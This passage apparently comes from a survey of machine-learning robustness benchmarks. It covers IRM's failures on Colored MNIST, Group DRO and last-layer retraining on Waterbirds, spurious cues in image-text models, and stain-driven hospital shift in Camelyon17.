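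With the original probabilities, IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ finds the right predictor, which ignores colour and outputs 0.5 with the sign that the digit indicates. But Kamath and colleagues found that this no longer holds when the digit is the more reliable feature. In their example, the digit is wrong 10% of the time, while the colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain.

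The next table shows the predictions in this example. Positive numbers point towards the label that the digit indicates. The first three rows give the true average label, calculated from the probabilities, and the last column gives half the mean squared error in the test domain.

| | Digit and colour agree | Digit and colour conflict | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average, first training domain | 0.95 | 0.38 | |
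| True average, second training domain | 0.93 | 0.50 | |
| True average, test domain | 0.00 | 0.98 | |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

(The test loss for ERM is the published figure. The predictions in the same row imply 0.30, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

Exact IRM ignores colour, but IRMv1 relies on it even more than ERM does and still has zero penalty. The IRMv1 predictor's output is slightly too high in both training domains when digit and colour agree, and too low in both when they conflict. Multiplying all outputs by a single number $w$ can't correct errors in opposite directions, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero. This predictor fails the exact definition, which requires the average label at each output value to be the same in both domains. Where the output is 0.29, the average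 label is 0.38 in one domain and 0.50 in the other.

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 keeps selecting the same predictor however many training domains one adds, provided that the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each of them. In this example, that harms confidence but not accuracy. All three predictors follow the digit whenever it conflicts with the colour, so they give the same answers and are right 90% of the time even in the test domain.

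The effect was weaker in trained networks than in the calculation. Using 100 random choices of hyperparameters and training data, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original Colored MNIST. With the counterexample's probabilities, the two methods did about equally well. The disadvantage of IRMv1 was clearer when the network processed the grey image and the colour separately, a setup closer to the two-bit model.

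Kamath and colleagues also found that the strict version of the linear constraint is fragile. It recovered the right predictor from three training domains, but when they changed the flipping probabilities by at most half a percentage point, about as much as random sampling might, the only predictor that satisfied the constraint was one that outputs zero for every image. In practice, $\lambda$ therefore has to be large enough to discourage the use of colour without enforcing exact invariance on noisy data, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.

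Exact IRM also has a weakness. In another of their examples, two features are invariant, but only one has the same loss in every domain. The other has a lower loss in the training domains but a higher loss in some others, and IRM selects it because it compares only training losses.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves more generally that a small IRMv1 penalty gives only weak protection against representations built on spurious features. In experiments in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021), IRMv1 failed to find an invariant predictor when it had too little data per domain, even though its penalty was close to zero.

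### Too few domains

The objections of Rosenfeld and colleagues apply to IRM more generally, including the exact version. In their model, each example has invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and environmental features, whose average values for each label vary between domains. When the input is a linear function of these features and training data are unlimited, linear IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more training domains than environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are as many environmental features as training domains, or more, its best solution uses environmental features and has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor.

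A variation on Colored MNIST shows why. Suppose each picture also had a coloured border that disagreed with the label in 10% of cases in the first training domain and 20% in the second, while the digit's colour disagreed in 20% and 10%. The number of red marks, counting both digit and border, would then be invariant, although neither colour would be on its own. If the classes are equally common, a picture with two red marks has about a 97% chance of having label 1 in both domains, and a picture with one has a 50% chance. A predictor that counts red marks would satisfy the definition of invariance exactly over the two training domains and average 85% accuracy there, ten points more than a predictor that uses shape. If both colours disagreed with the label 90% of the time in the test domain, its accuracy would fall to 10%.

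Colored MNIST has two training domains and one spurious feature, so it falls on the favourable side of the theorem's threshold. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the dataset's features are not Gaussian and the networks are not linear. But the comparison suggests that success with colour is weak evidence of success with photographs, which may have many unstable features. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged part of this gap. Their own guarantee covers only linear representations and can require more domains as the number of input dimensions grows, and they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

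For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features on nearly all inputs from the training domains but uses them almost everywhere else. Its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. On a sufficiently different domain, the predictor behaves like ERM, and if the correlations are reversed there, it is wrong almost every time. They conclude that IRM can't be trusted in this setting unless the training domains roughly cover the possible test domains, in which case ERM should do well too.

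This construction needs training domains that barely overlap, as Kamath and colleagues point out. The two training domains in Colored MNIST overlap completely, since every combination of digit and colour occurs in both. To see what happens when the overlap is not complete, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version called CMNIST+. It has three colours, and 90% of images have label 1 in one training domain, compared with 10% in the other. Colour helps to identify the domain, and knowing the domain is enough to predict the label with 90% accuracy.

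A network can then represent each image by the domain it appears to come from. The two domains share no feature values at which to compare them under the definition of invariance, so the penalty can't discourage the shortcut. Guo and colleagues found that IRM's accuracy on the test domain dropped sharply once the colours matched the intended pattern in more than 75% of cases, and that balancing the two classes within each domain did not solve the problem. They attribute IRM's success on the original dataset partly to the similarity of its two training domains, because a network gains little by distinguishing between them.

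Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how differently the domains shift the spurious features, and show that a few diverse domains can be more informative than many similar ones. They also construct problems with only two domains in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a manageable amount of data, but no fast algorithm could. This second result concerns the worst case and relies on the unproven assumption that a related search problem is hard. Still, it means that a failure to find the invariant feature need not be due to the particular penalty used.

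### An artificial test with a known answer

The dataset is also easy to criticise. It has only two training domains and one spurious feature, colour, which the designers chose and which is visible at a glance. The test domain almost completely reverses the correlation between colour and label, which a real change of hospital or camera would rarely do.

The size of the reversal determines which method looks better. The colour rule beats the shape rule as long as colour and label disagree in fewer than 25% of cases. If the test domain had 22% disagreement instead of 90%, a perfectly invariant model would still score 75%, but a model that followed only colour would score 78%. Colored MNIST measures how much accuracy a model loses by relying on colour in an extreme case, but not how often such cases arise.

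The dataset's simplicity makes the results unusually easy to interpret. For most image datasets, nobody knows the best possible accuracy or which features a perfectly invariant model would use. On Colored MNIST, a test accuracy near 10% indicates reliance on colour, and one near 75% indicates reliance on shape. Shape alone cannot produce an accuracy well above 75%, so such a score would suggest that information about the reversed colours had leaked into training or model selection.

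Critics of IRM used the fact that Colored MNIST has a known solution to study why methods fail on it. Kamath and colleagues could calculate the predictor that each objective prefers and then check whether networks behaved the same way, which separates a flaw in the objective from a failure of optimisation. Guo and colleagues changed the colours and label frequencies while keeping the digits, so they could link the failure to the domains themselves. A method that succeeds on Colored MNIST may still fail elsewhere.

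### Recent uses

Researchers still use Colored MNIST in 2025 and 2026, mostly as a controlled check alongside more realistic data. They often change how the dataset is built, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

Several papers vary the information the learner gets about the domains. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) provides only one training distribution, with 10% disagreement between colour and label, so the learner can't compare domains. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) orders the training data so that the distribution changes halfway through. *GRIT* (2025) keeps the original probabilities but adds 256 pairs of images, each showing the same digit in both colours, as direct evidence that colour should not matter. It also assigns digits to the training, validation and test sets before colouring them, so the same handwritten digit can't appear in two sets in different colours.

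Other versions make the domains more varied. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) changes the digits' colour and also rotates them by an angle that depends on the domain, to test whether a method still uses shape as the training domains become more diverse. *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026) uses six training domains of 5,000 images each.

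*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) questions whether a model should ignore colour. Its labels depend on whether the digit is odd or even. In one set of experiments, colour gives no further information about the label once this is known, while in another it directly influences the label. Because the exact probabilities are known, the paper can compare each method's accuracy with the best possible in each test domain.

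Two papers use the dataset to study error bounds and optimisers rather than training methods for invariance. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) estimates an upper bound on the test error of networks at different stages of training. The bound followed the true error closely on Colored MNIST but was looser on PACS, the dataset of cartoons, photographs and other styles. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) compares optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, on a version where the background colour matches the label in 99% of training images.

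*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) also applies the recipe to language, testing IRM on text classification with training domains that differ by design in the strength of a spurious correlation. Lopez-Paz goes further and argues that we should judge a statement's truth by whether it holds across relevant changes of environment, rather than by its probability under a language model.

Colored MNIST can also test worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by colour and label. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) varies the strength of the correlation between the two. At 90%, ERM reached 7.8% on its worst group and Group DRO reached 72.7%. At 99%, Group DRO fell to 38.7%. Unlike IRM in the original experiment, Group DRO uses group labels, which here indicate which feature might be spurious. Even these labels were of limited help when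 very few training images had the unusual colour for their label.

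## Background: Waterbirds and performance on the worst group

Waterbirds tests for the same kind of shortcut as Colored MNIST, but in photographs, with backgrounds in place of colour. Unlike Colored MNIST, it has no deliberately flipped labels, so a model that recognised every bird could in principle score close to 100%. The correlation between bird and background disappears in the test set instead of reversing, as the colour correlation does in Colored MNIST.

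### How the images are made

Sagawa and colleagues started from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of photographs that come with the species and a pixel-by-pixel outline of each bird. They labelled 17 kinds of seabird and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and the rest as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of location photographs. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

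In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. If the test set had kept the training proportions, the rare groups would have contained too few images to measure accuracy well.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
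|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |

Sagawa and colleagues give only the training total and the size of the smallest group. Later papers give the other training counts, but some assign counts to the wrong groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) both describe the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water and the 56 as landbirds on water, but in the original paper the smallest group is waterbirds on land.

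The test counts are the usual ones for the dataset. The original paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which supports the figure of 642 because the binomial standard deviation for that many examples, $\sqrt{0.914 \times 0.086 / 642}$, is also 1.1 points.

A classifier that predicts "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Its accuracy is exactly 50% on the test set and 0% on the two minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Always predicting "landbird" would raise test accuracy to 78%, but worst-group accuracy would still be 0%.

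Papers on Waterbirds usually report a different average. Sagawa and colleagues calculate test accuracy for each group, then weight the four results by the groups' shares of the training set. By that measure, the background rule has an average test accuracy of 95%. The reported average therefore estimates in-distribution accuracy and is little help in detecting reliance on the shortcut.

### Group DRO and regularisation

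For the four groups of Waterbirds, with $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the Group DRO objective is:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. After computing the loss $\ell$ on an example from group $g$, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights so they sum to 1. It then updates the network by an amount proportional to $q_g$. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges for convex losses, but deep networks have non-convex losses.

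A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, which brings all four training losses close to zero. The network is then nearly optimal for both ERM and Group DRO, even if it does badly on new images from the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added regularisation, either a stronger penalty on large weights or early stopping, to stop the model from fitting its training data too closely.

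Their network was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The table gives its test accuracy in percent.

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty, 300 passes through the data | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Penalty 10,000 times stronger | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Standard penalty, one pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
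| Strong penalty and adjustment for group size | – | – | 93.7 | 90.5 |
| Best settings on the validation set | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

Regularisation alone made ERM much worse on the worst group. When a network can't fit every training example, minimising the average loss favours the large groups. With the strong penalty, ERM was right on only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO.

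Without strong regularisation, Group DRO scored 17 points higher than ERM on the worst group in Waterbirds, but both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group in CelebA, the paper's face dataset. The paper's conclusion that Group DRO needs strong regularisation to beat ERM therefore holds for CelebA but not for Waterbirds.

The adjustment for group size adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, because accuracy tends to drop more between training and test for small groups. With the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. At $C = 2$, the value with the best validation result, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

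Sagawa and colleagues also trained ERM on images sampled equally often from all four groups. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.0%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary ERM, so most of the gain over ordinary ERM came from giving the rare groups more weight, not from adjusting the weights during training.

After one pass over the training data, ERM had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to the background rule's 95% and 0%. With longer training, its worst-group accuracy rose to 60.0%, so the network had started to make some use of the birds.

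### Having a feature and using it

Kirichenko and colleagues investigated how much an ERM network learns about the birds. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on the ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey test images |
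|---|---|---|
| Bird and background match in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Match in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched bird and background scored 94% with the backgrounds removed. It had the features needed to recognise the birds, but the background often outweighed them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In an invented example, a gull adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the picture as "landbird", but it would classify the same gull correctly on a grey background.

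The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy was 75.2%, about as low as that of the network trained on the usual data. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently cause errors without any spurious correlation in the training set, which makes worst-group accuracy harder to interpret.

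When Kirichenko and colleagues made the background the label, networks used the bird as a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy fell to 77.4% with a 95% match between bird and background, and to 36.1% with a 100% match. So the Waterbirds results also don't mean that networks simply prefer backgrounds to objects.

Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, changes only the last layer of the network, which computes a weighted sum of the 2,048 features from the earlier layers. They train the whole network with ERM, discard the last layer, and fit a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from each group, about 500 validation images for Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for Group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

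Retraining the last layer on balanced training images worked almost as well when the earlier layers had never been trained on the minority groups. It raised such a network's worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. The paper also cites later work that found ERM's features highly competitive with Group DRO's. Much of Group DRO's advantage may therefore come from how the last layer weights the features.

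However, the features for recognising birds need not have come from Waterbirds. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a study of the animal pictures in ImageNet, counts 57 classes of birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much this pretraining contributed:

| Starting weights | Earlier layers trained on Waterbirds | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Yes | 74.9% | 92.9% |
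| ImageNet | No | – | 88.7% |
| Random | Yes | 6.9% | 53.9% |

After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with features learned only from ImageNet and 53.9% with features learned only from Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, then, ordinary training's apparent success in learning to recognise the bird is mostly due to pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that fewer than 5,000 images are too few to learn good features from scratch. On CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0% without any pretraining.

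They also trained a small network from scratch on a five-class version of Colored MNIST, where colour matched the class in 99.5% of training images. Replacing the network's last layer raised its worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%.

Such results show that the earlier layers contain the information, but not necessarily that training put it there. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to tell 0s from 1s, then fitted a new last layer to images that also contained a 7 or a 9. The network could then tell the 7s from the 9s with 92.5% accuracy, although its original training had never required this.

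### Balancing and the use of group labels

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether special training methods were needed. They discarded images at random until each group had 56, which left 224 of the 4,795 training images. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 trained with ERM on this subset reached 89.1% on the worst group, compared with 87.1% for their own runs of Group DRO. The difference is within the variation between runs, but subsampling was much faster. Keeping all the images and sampling equally often from each group gave 87.6%.

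Subsampling depends less on regularisation than the other methods. Over four datasets, removing strong regularisation lowered its performance by 1.5 points on average, compared with 12 for drawing equally from each group and 10.3 for Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues explain this using a linear classifier that can separate the classes perfectly. If it is trained for long enough with logistic regression, it converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have. Removing examples can move that boundary, because it depends on the examples closest to it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for maximum-margin classifiers of this kind, discarding data to balance the groups can reduce the worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are relatively common.

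Group DRO beat balancing on a dataset of sentence pairs, where it was more than eight points ahead of the next best method. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that simple balancing works best when the spurious correlation covers most of the data, as it does in Waterbirds. They also ask whether benchmarks that a model can solve with so little data are too easy.

Their finding that plain ERM reached 85.5% complicates earlier comparisons. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60.0% to 63.7% for well-fitted ERM networks, and Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 74.9%. The ERM score is very sensitive to training choices. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the penalty on large weights by ten lowered it from 74.9% to 24.1%, but retraining the last layer still brought that network up to 88.0%. Part of a new method's apparent advantage can therefore come from a weak baseline.

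Tuning for the worst group requires a validation set with group labels, even for methods that don't use them in training. *Just Train Twice* (2021), one such method, trains a model briefly with ERM, then trains another that sees the first one's mistakes more often, on the assumption that many of those mistakes come from the minority groups. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much several methods depend on group labels in the validation set by tuning for average validation accuracy instead. Over their four datasets, which include the online comment dataset CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 19.7 for *Just Train Twice*, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for balanced subsampling.

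Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their validation set is unusually helpful. An ordinary validation set would have the same skewed proportions as the training data, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. The balanced set also helps last-layer retraining directly, because about 500 images split equally among the four groups include roughly 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the whole training set contains.

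Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels should use them to improve the model, not only to choose its settings. The labels don't have to be perfect. On CelebA, where the shortcut for hair colour is gender, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. But using group labels this way still requires someone to suspect the right shortcut, or something close to it.

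### Label errors and habitat

*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a paper on distinguishing similar categories such as bird species, cites an error rate of about 4% in CUB's species labels. The rate in Waterbirds is probably lower, because confusing one gull with another doesn't change the label "waterbird". But a few errors could matter in a group of 56 images, and they also make it hard to interpret small differences between methods that score above 90%.

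A more basic objection is that habitat is real evidence of a bird's type. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding spurious correlations without group labels, describes the 95% match as a distribution that could arise in real data. In the training set, 85% of pictures with water show a waterbird and 98% of pictures with forest show a landbird. When a bird is too small or blurred to identify, it makes sense to use the background if new pictures will follow the same pattern.

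In Sagawa and colleagues' best runs, Group DRO did better than ERM on the worst group but worse on average. On 1,000 new pictures with the same mix of groups as the training data, ERM would make about 30 errors and Group DRO about 65. On 1,000 pictures from each model's worst group, ERM would make 363 errors and Group DRO 86. The better choice depends on how often unusual combinations of bird and background will occur and how much errors on them matter.

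The defence of Waterbirds is that the species determines the label, so the correct answer should not change when the same bird appears against a different background. Only 22% of test images with water show a waterbird, so using water to predict a waterbird, as the training pattern suggests, would usually give the wrong answer on those images. But Sagawa and colleagues chose that percentage. The benchmark shows how much a model relies on the background, but whether that reliance is a mistake depends on where people will use the model.

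### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many papers still compare methods on Waterbirds by worst-group accuracy, though researchers also use the dataset to test the detection of new categories. The best worst-group scores are now very close together. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used an image generator to give each training bird four new backgrounds, trained a network to represent the same bird similarly on all of them, and then applied Group DRO. They report 92.5% on the worst group, compared with 92.3% for last-layer retraining and 91.6% for ordinary Group DRO.

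If the worst group is waterbirds on land, 0.2 points is about one test image. Kirichenko and colleagues report 92.9% for last-layer retraining, which is higher than the new result. It is also higher than the 91.9% they got by training on data without the correlation, so last-layer retraining may already undo most of the correlation's effect on accuracy. Yadav and colleagues report a much larger difference on MetaShift, another dataset with spurious contexts, with 81.7% for their method and 72.8% for last-layer retraining.

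Some papers use Waterbirds for a different task, such as domain adaptation in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026). That paper's method is designed to handle uncertainty about both the test inputs and how inputs relate to labels. Because it also trains on unlabelled test-domain images, its scores are not directly comparable with those of methods that use only the training set.

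*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a detector to separate birds from backgrounds, using only 287 images with hand-labelled masks. It also tests an image-text model, which answers written questions about pictures, by asking whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird and adding the instruction "Ignore the background for your answer." This differs from the original test because the shortcut is named in the prompt and the model doesn't need to learn from the skewed training set.

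### Shortcuts in image-text models

Image-text models learn from so much data that nobody can list in advance all the correlations they might have picked up. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for them by starting from a model's errors. They collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly on four existing benchmarks. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to misleading cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.

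For each case, they generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to say it is raining in a sunny scene. They kept a case only if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. This left 124 cues, each with one original question and ten generated images containing the cue.

All 15 models tested did worse on the original questions than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. The best two reached 37.9%. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the questions were chosen for having a tempting wrong answer that had already misled GPT-4o. On the generated images with the cue, o4-mini did best, with 51.5%. The score for o3 was 50.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, but those questions show different scenes, so the gap also includes differences in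 difficulty.

None of these models is newer than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were released in April 2025, so these scores don't show how well models from late 2026 handle such cues.

Asking GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking it only to reason step by step raised the score to 25.0%.

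Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, helped more. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on some of the cues and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 45.6% with training on the original questions, and to 78.4% with the generated images. But its overall performance fell by about 14 points, which suggests that the shortcuts had often helped it answer correctly.

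## Hospital: Camelyon17 and differences in how images are made

The shift in Camelyon17 comes from differences in how hospitals prepare and scan tissue. Researchers therefore have to find out what differs between the training and test data, whereas in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds the shortcut and its strength were set deliberately.

### From slides to patches

In the original challenge, which Bándi and colleagues described in 2018, entrants used all of a breast cancer patient's slides to determine how far the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The full collection has 1,000 slides. Koh and colleagues used the 50 with tumour annotations, ten from each hospital, for the simpler task of deciding whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour.

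Koh and colleagues worked at a quarter of the full resolution in each direction, so each pixel is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and cut each slide into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The label depends only on the central 32 by 32 pixels. A patch counts as tumour if at least one of these pixels shows tumour, and as normal if none do and at least 20% of the square is normal tissue. They discarded the remaining patches, whose centres are mostly empty background. They then kept nearly all the tumour patches and sampled normal ones at random until the two classes were equally common in every hospital, so knowing which hospital a patch comes from doesn't help predict its label.

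| Part of the dataset | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

The test set has 85,054 patches, but they all come from only ten slides. Slides with large tumours supply more patches, so average accuracy depends heavily on a few pieces of tissue.

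The ID validation set is also unusually easy. Each patch starts 32 pixels from the next, so neighbours share two-thirds of their pixels, and a validation patch can overlap patches from the training set. Accuracy on it is probably higher than it would be on a new patient at the same hospital. Koh and colleagues provide no ID test set, because in practice nobody would have labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches.

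### What differs between hospitals

Tissue is almost transparent, so laboratories stain it, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. The shades depend on how each laboratory prepares its slides and on the scanner that photographs them. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked most distinctive, so a model's score there isn't an estimate of its accuracy at a typical new hospital.

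The patients also differ between hospitals. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that most patients at two of the training hospitals had an earlier stage of cancer (pN1), while nearly half of those at the third had a later stage (pN2). The stage reflects the number and size of the tumours in the lymph nodes, and correlates with how the tumour tissue looks. Some differences between hospitals therefore help in recognising tumours.

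Koh and colleagues cite work by Tellez and colleagues, who found that staining was the main source of variation in these slides. Gao and colleagues suggest how staining misleads a network. In the training hospitals, tumour and normal patches differ in average colour, so a network can do well by learning a colour threshold. At a hospital with a different stain, that threshold may be wrong.

### Baseline results and the spread between runs

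Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier, from random starting weights. They used images from the fourth hospital to choose the hyperparameters and the stopping point. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Data | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 93.2 (5.2) | 93.7 (5.2) | 91.6 (7.7) | 95.4 (3.6) |
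| OOD validation | 84.9 (3.1) | 85.5 (2.2) | 86.2 (1.4) | 86.2 (1.4) |
| Test | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) |

ERM's accuracy was about 8 points below its in-distribution (ID) score at the fourth hospital and 23 points below it at the fifth. To check whether the test patches were simply harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, closing about half of the gap to the ID score.

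The ten ERM runs used the same hyperparameters and test patches. They differed only in the random seed, which affects things such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, chance alone can produce differences as large as those that papers report between methods.

The average of ten such runs has a standard error of $6.4/\sqrt{10} = 2.0$ points. The difference between ERM and Group DRO is 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 3.1, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. CORAL scores 10.8 points below ERM, a difference over three times its standard error and hard to attribute to chance. With three runs per method, the standard error of a difference would be about 5 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 80 runs of each method.

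Reporting only the best run would be even worse. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten ERM runs will score about 80% on average, which would look like a ten-point improvement even though the method had not changed.

Accuracy varied far more between runs at the fifth hospital, used for testing, than at the fourth, used for validation. Koh and colleagues conclude that researchers can't reliably use the training and validation data to identify the models that will do well at the fifth. They ask for ten runs in leaderboard submissions for this dataset, compared with three for most of the others.

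### Building in knowledge of stains

If stain colour is the main problem, one remedy is to vary it during training. Gao and colleagues used stain colour jitter, a method from earlier pathology research. It first estimates how much of each dye is present at each pixel. Dye absorbs light multiplicatively, so the calculation uses logarithms:

$$S = -\log(x + \epsilon)\,M^{-1} \qquad\qquad x' = \exp\!\big[-(\alpha S + \beta)\,M\big] - \epsilon$$

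Here $x$ contains the red, green and blue values, $M$ is a fixed matrix describing the colours of the dyes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The method draws $\alpha$ at random between $1-\sigma$ and $1+\sigma$ and $\beta$ between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, then converts the altered dye amounts back into an image $x'$. The cells keep their shapes, but the patch looks as if another laboratory had stained it.

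Gao and colleagues kept the DenseNet-121 with random starting weights and used one learning rate for all methods, because they found that the learning rate affected how the methods compared. The next table gives accuracy in percent over 20 runs, this time with standard errors in brackets. RandAugment applies generic random changes to images, and DANN trains a network's features so that a second network can't predict which hospital an image came from.

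| Training | ID validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 89.3 (2.0) | 65.2 (2.6) |
| DANN | 86.1 (2.1) | 64.5 (1.9) |
| IRM | 88.0 (2.3) | 62.4 (3.1) |
| CORAL | 92.3 (1.1) | 62.3 (3.0) |
| RandAugment | 94.9 (1.0) | 75.3 (1.7) |
| Stain colour jitter | 96.7 (0.1) | 90.5 (0.9) |

Stain colour jitter raised test accuracy by 25 points and narrowed the gap between ID and test accuracy from 24 points to 6. This is strong evidence that colour causes most of the drop in accuracy, since only the colours of the training images changed. The spread between runs, converted to standard deviations, also fell from about 12 points to 4. Part of the gain may not be specific to new hospitals, because ID accuracy rose by 7 points as well.

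CORAL, IRM and DANN had hospital labels but no information about stains, and none improved on plain ERM. Gao and colleagues explain such failures with a linear model in which each domain has many attributes. Some of these, which they call robust, help predict the label in every domain. The others are spurious. Suppose that a method removes all features that depend on the domain, including the robust ones, and call the resulting excess error $C$. Without augmentation, a model trained on $D$ domains with $p$ attributes has an expected excess error of at least

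$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right) \quad \text{if } D < p$$

With three hospitals and 100 attributes, this is 97% of $C$, even with unlimited images from each hospital. More images don't help because the model still has only three examples of how hospitals differ. Targeted augmentation randomises the spurious attributes and leaves the robust ones unchanged, so the model has fewer attributes to learn about. Its excess error then shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log D / D$.

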